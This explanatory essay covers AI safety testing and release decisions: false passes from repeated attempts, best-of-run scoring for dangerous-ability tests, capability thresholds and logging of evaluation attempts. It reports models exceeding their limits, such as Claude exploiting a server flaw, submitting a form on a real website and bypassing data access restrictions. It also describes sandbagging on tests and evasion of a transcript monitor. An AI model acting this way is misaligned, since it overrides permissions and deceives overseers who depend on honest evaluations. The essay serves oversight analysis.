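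The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a commercially important model, which makes the company's other passes stronger evidence, since a test that no model ever fails provides no evidence about the models that pass. None of the news reports gives the pass mark or the size of the shortfall. The later history of the model matters as much as the failure. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI will investigate the cause and continue to refine the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6.

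A refined version would be a new candidate, and repeated attempts are most dangerous after a near miss. Suppose the limit is a 5% harmful rate and the failed model's true rate is 6%. A new version that was no safer would pass the plain gate, with 200 fresh prompts, about a third of the time. With three such versions, the chance of at least one pass would be about 70%. A reader who later sees a pass will want to know how many versions came in between and whether the new tests used the scenarios OpenAI had studied to make its repairs.

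Developers sometimes delay a model for reasons other than a failed test. In late November 2026, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, to improve security and alignment standards first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay was based on a judgment about readiness, so it gives no information about how candidate models perform on the tests they must pass to proceed.

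### Why the direction reverses for dangerous abilities

Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do, and the developer hopes for few harmful responses. Tests of dangerous ability measure what it can do, such as breaking into a secure computer system. The developer wants the model to fail these tests, because a success may trigger stricter protections. Rerunning an ability test and keeping the model's best performance therefore makes release harder, so it is the cautious choice.

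Suppose a model needs stricter protections if it solves more than 5% of a set of dangerous tasks, and each run has 200 tasks.

| Result that counts | Model that really solves 7% appears to be within the limit | Model that really solves 3% appears to be within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 16.6% | 96.0% |
| The lowest score of five runs | 59.7% | over 99.9% |
| The highest score of five runs | about 0.01% | about 82% |

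*Effect of choosing among five independent runs of a dangerous-ability test, with at most 10 of 200 tasks solved.*

Taking the highest score makes it very unlikely that the more dangerous model ends up without the protections, but it imposes unnecessary protections on the safer one about 18% of the time. The best run also often reflects the risk more accurately. An attacker can retry and needs only one working exploit, so the average success rate is not the most important measure. Ordinary tests also tend to understate ability, because the model refuses, the prompts are poor or the budget runs out.

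OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra followed this logic. It counted refusals as successes in its biological and chemical tests, to get an upper bound on what the model could do. It also reported "pass@4" results on a cyber test, which by the usual definition counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. High scores can still mislead if the model has memorised the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, and OpenAI suspected that training data had inflated the result. It built a replacement from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

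A developer who wants a model to score low on an ability test gains by testing too little rather than by testing repeatedly. If a model succeeds in one of every hundred attempts on average, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed. A reported failure therefore means little unless the developer also discloses how many attempts the model had and how much effort went into each.

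Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and treated danger in any of them as danger in all models of the same class, according to *Claude 4 You*, a review of the system card by the blogger thezvi. The company couldn't rule out that the model needed its AI Safety Level 3 protections, so it applied them without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof in the same place as the strict gate does. thezvi also criticises the company for relaxing one of the level's security requirements nine days earlier, a change that Anthropic called minor. If a developer can rewrite a requirement shortly before applying it, outsiders need a record of those changes as well as of the tests.

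Capability thresholds can also be so vague that no result clearly crosses them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), and decided that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. Graders had estimated that reproducing the work of the expert teams who tested it would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If nobody sets that number, each model can be modestly more capable than the last without ever crossing the threshold, much as small tolerated losses add up over successive upgrades.

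Anthropic's measure for AI research involves a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The Opus 5.5 card says the company's internal measures do not show one. thezvi reports that METR later estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. thezvi also objects to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the related threshold. METR's estimate concerned a different, internal model, so it does not settle the matter. But its range extends from below a doubling to well above it, so it can't rule out the danger. For Opus 4, Anthropic treated that kind of uncertainty as reason enough to act.

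METR tested an early version from the same family as Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. This is a cautious choice for an ability test, because the stronger version's result serves as an upper bound. Apollo's test of an early Opus 4 snapshot gave no such bound, because later training can make a model's behaviour better or worse.

Repeated runs don't help if the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this, in which another model read 1,000 random transcripts of dangerous-ability tests. The transcripts came from four snapshots: two partly trained, the final one, and a helpful-only one. If each supplied a quarter, finding no sandbagging in the final snapshot's 250 transcripts could not exclude it in up to 1.2% of that snapshot's tests. The check also works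 only if the model shows its intention in the text. OpenAI found that Astra can remain undetected when testers instruct it to underperform.

### Repeated testing and false passes

Companies acknowledge that they test models repeatedly, but this doesn't show that an unacceptable model has passed as a result. The known failures of released or internally used models appear to have a different cause.

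OpenAI ran its existing evaluations on its long-running model before employees used it, but the model then failed in situations those evaluations did not include. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists comparable cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round data access restrictions. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact, and it withholds details to protect the organisations involved. A developer who ran a fixed set of tests only once could have missed all of these failures because the tests covered too little, which an error budget does not correct.

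In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it rated misalignment risk less favourably because it was more uncertain after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

A model that passed through luck or overfitting would also score worse on new prompts of the same kind than on the prompts used in the release test. To check for this, an outsider needs the release score, the method for choosing prompts and the grader, and must test the released version again. Singh and colleagues could count private model versions on Chatbot Arena, which an outside organisation runs, but outsiders have no comparable record of tests inside a company. One of the Opus 4 co-authors was unsure whether the assessment had missed important problems and invited sceptics to find some. That would test how much the assessment covered, and comparing scores on old and new prompts would also be useful.

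### What safety frameworks add

Anthropic publishes a system card with each release. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It has also begun to issue separate reports on model behaviour more often. These reports give outsiders regular information about risk, but a risk report is not a log of evaluation attempts.

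A limit on attempts also needs a consequence when the attempts run out. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin. He says that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk, and that a second framework, written to supplement the policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biology questions. Those decisions are evidence of restraint, but they don't establish what a developer should do after a third failed attempt.

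Drug manufacturers must keep every test result and explain any they discard. A similar record for a safety test that a model must pass before release could be short. For example, a developer could state that a model passed on the third attempt with 24 harmful responses to 1,000 new prompts, under a limit of 32, after two earlier candidates had given 52 and 40. If an outside reviewer had access to the full prompts and responses, anyone could use that statement to recalculate the chance of a false pass.
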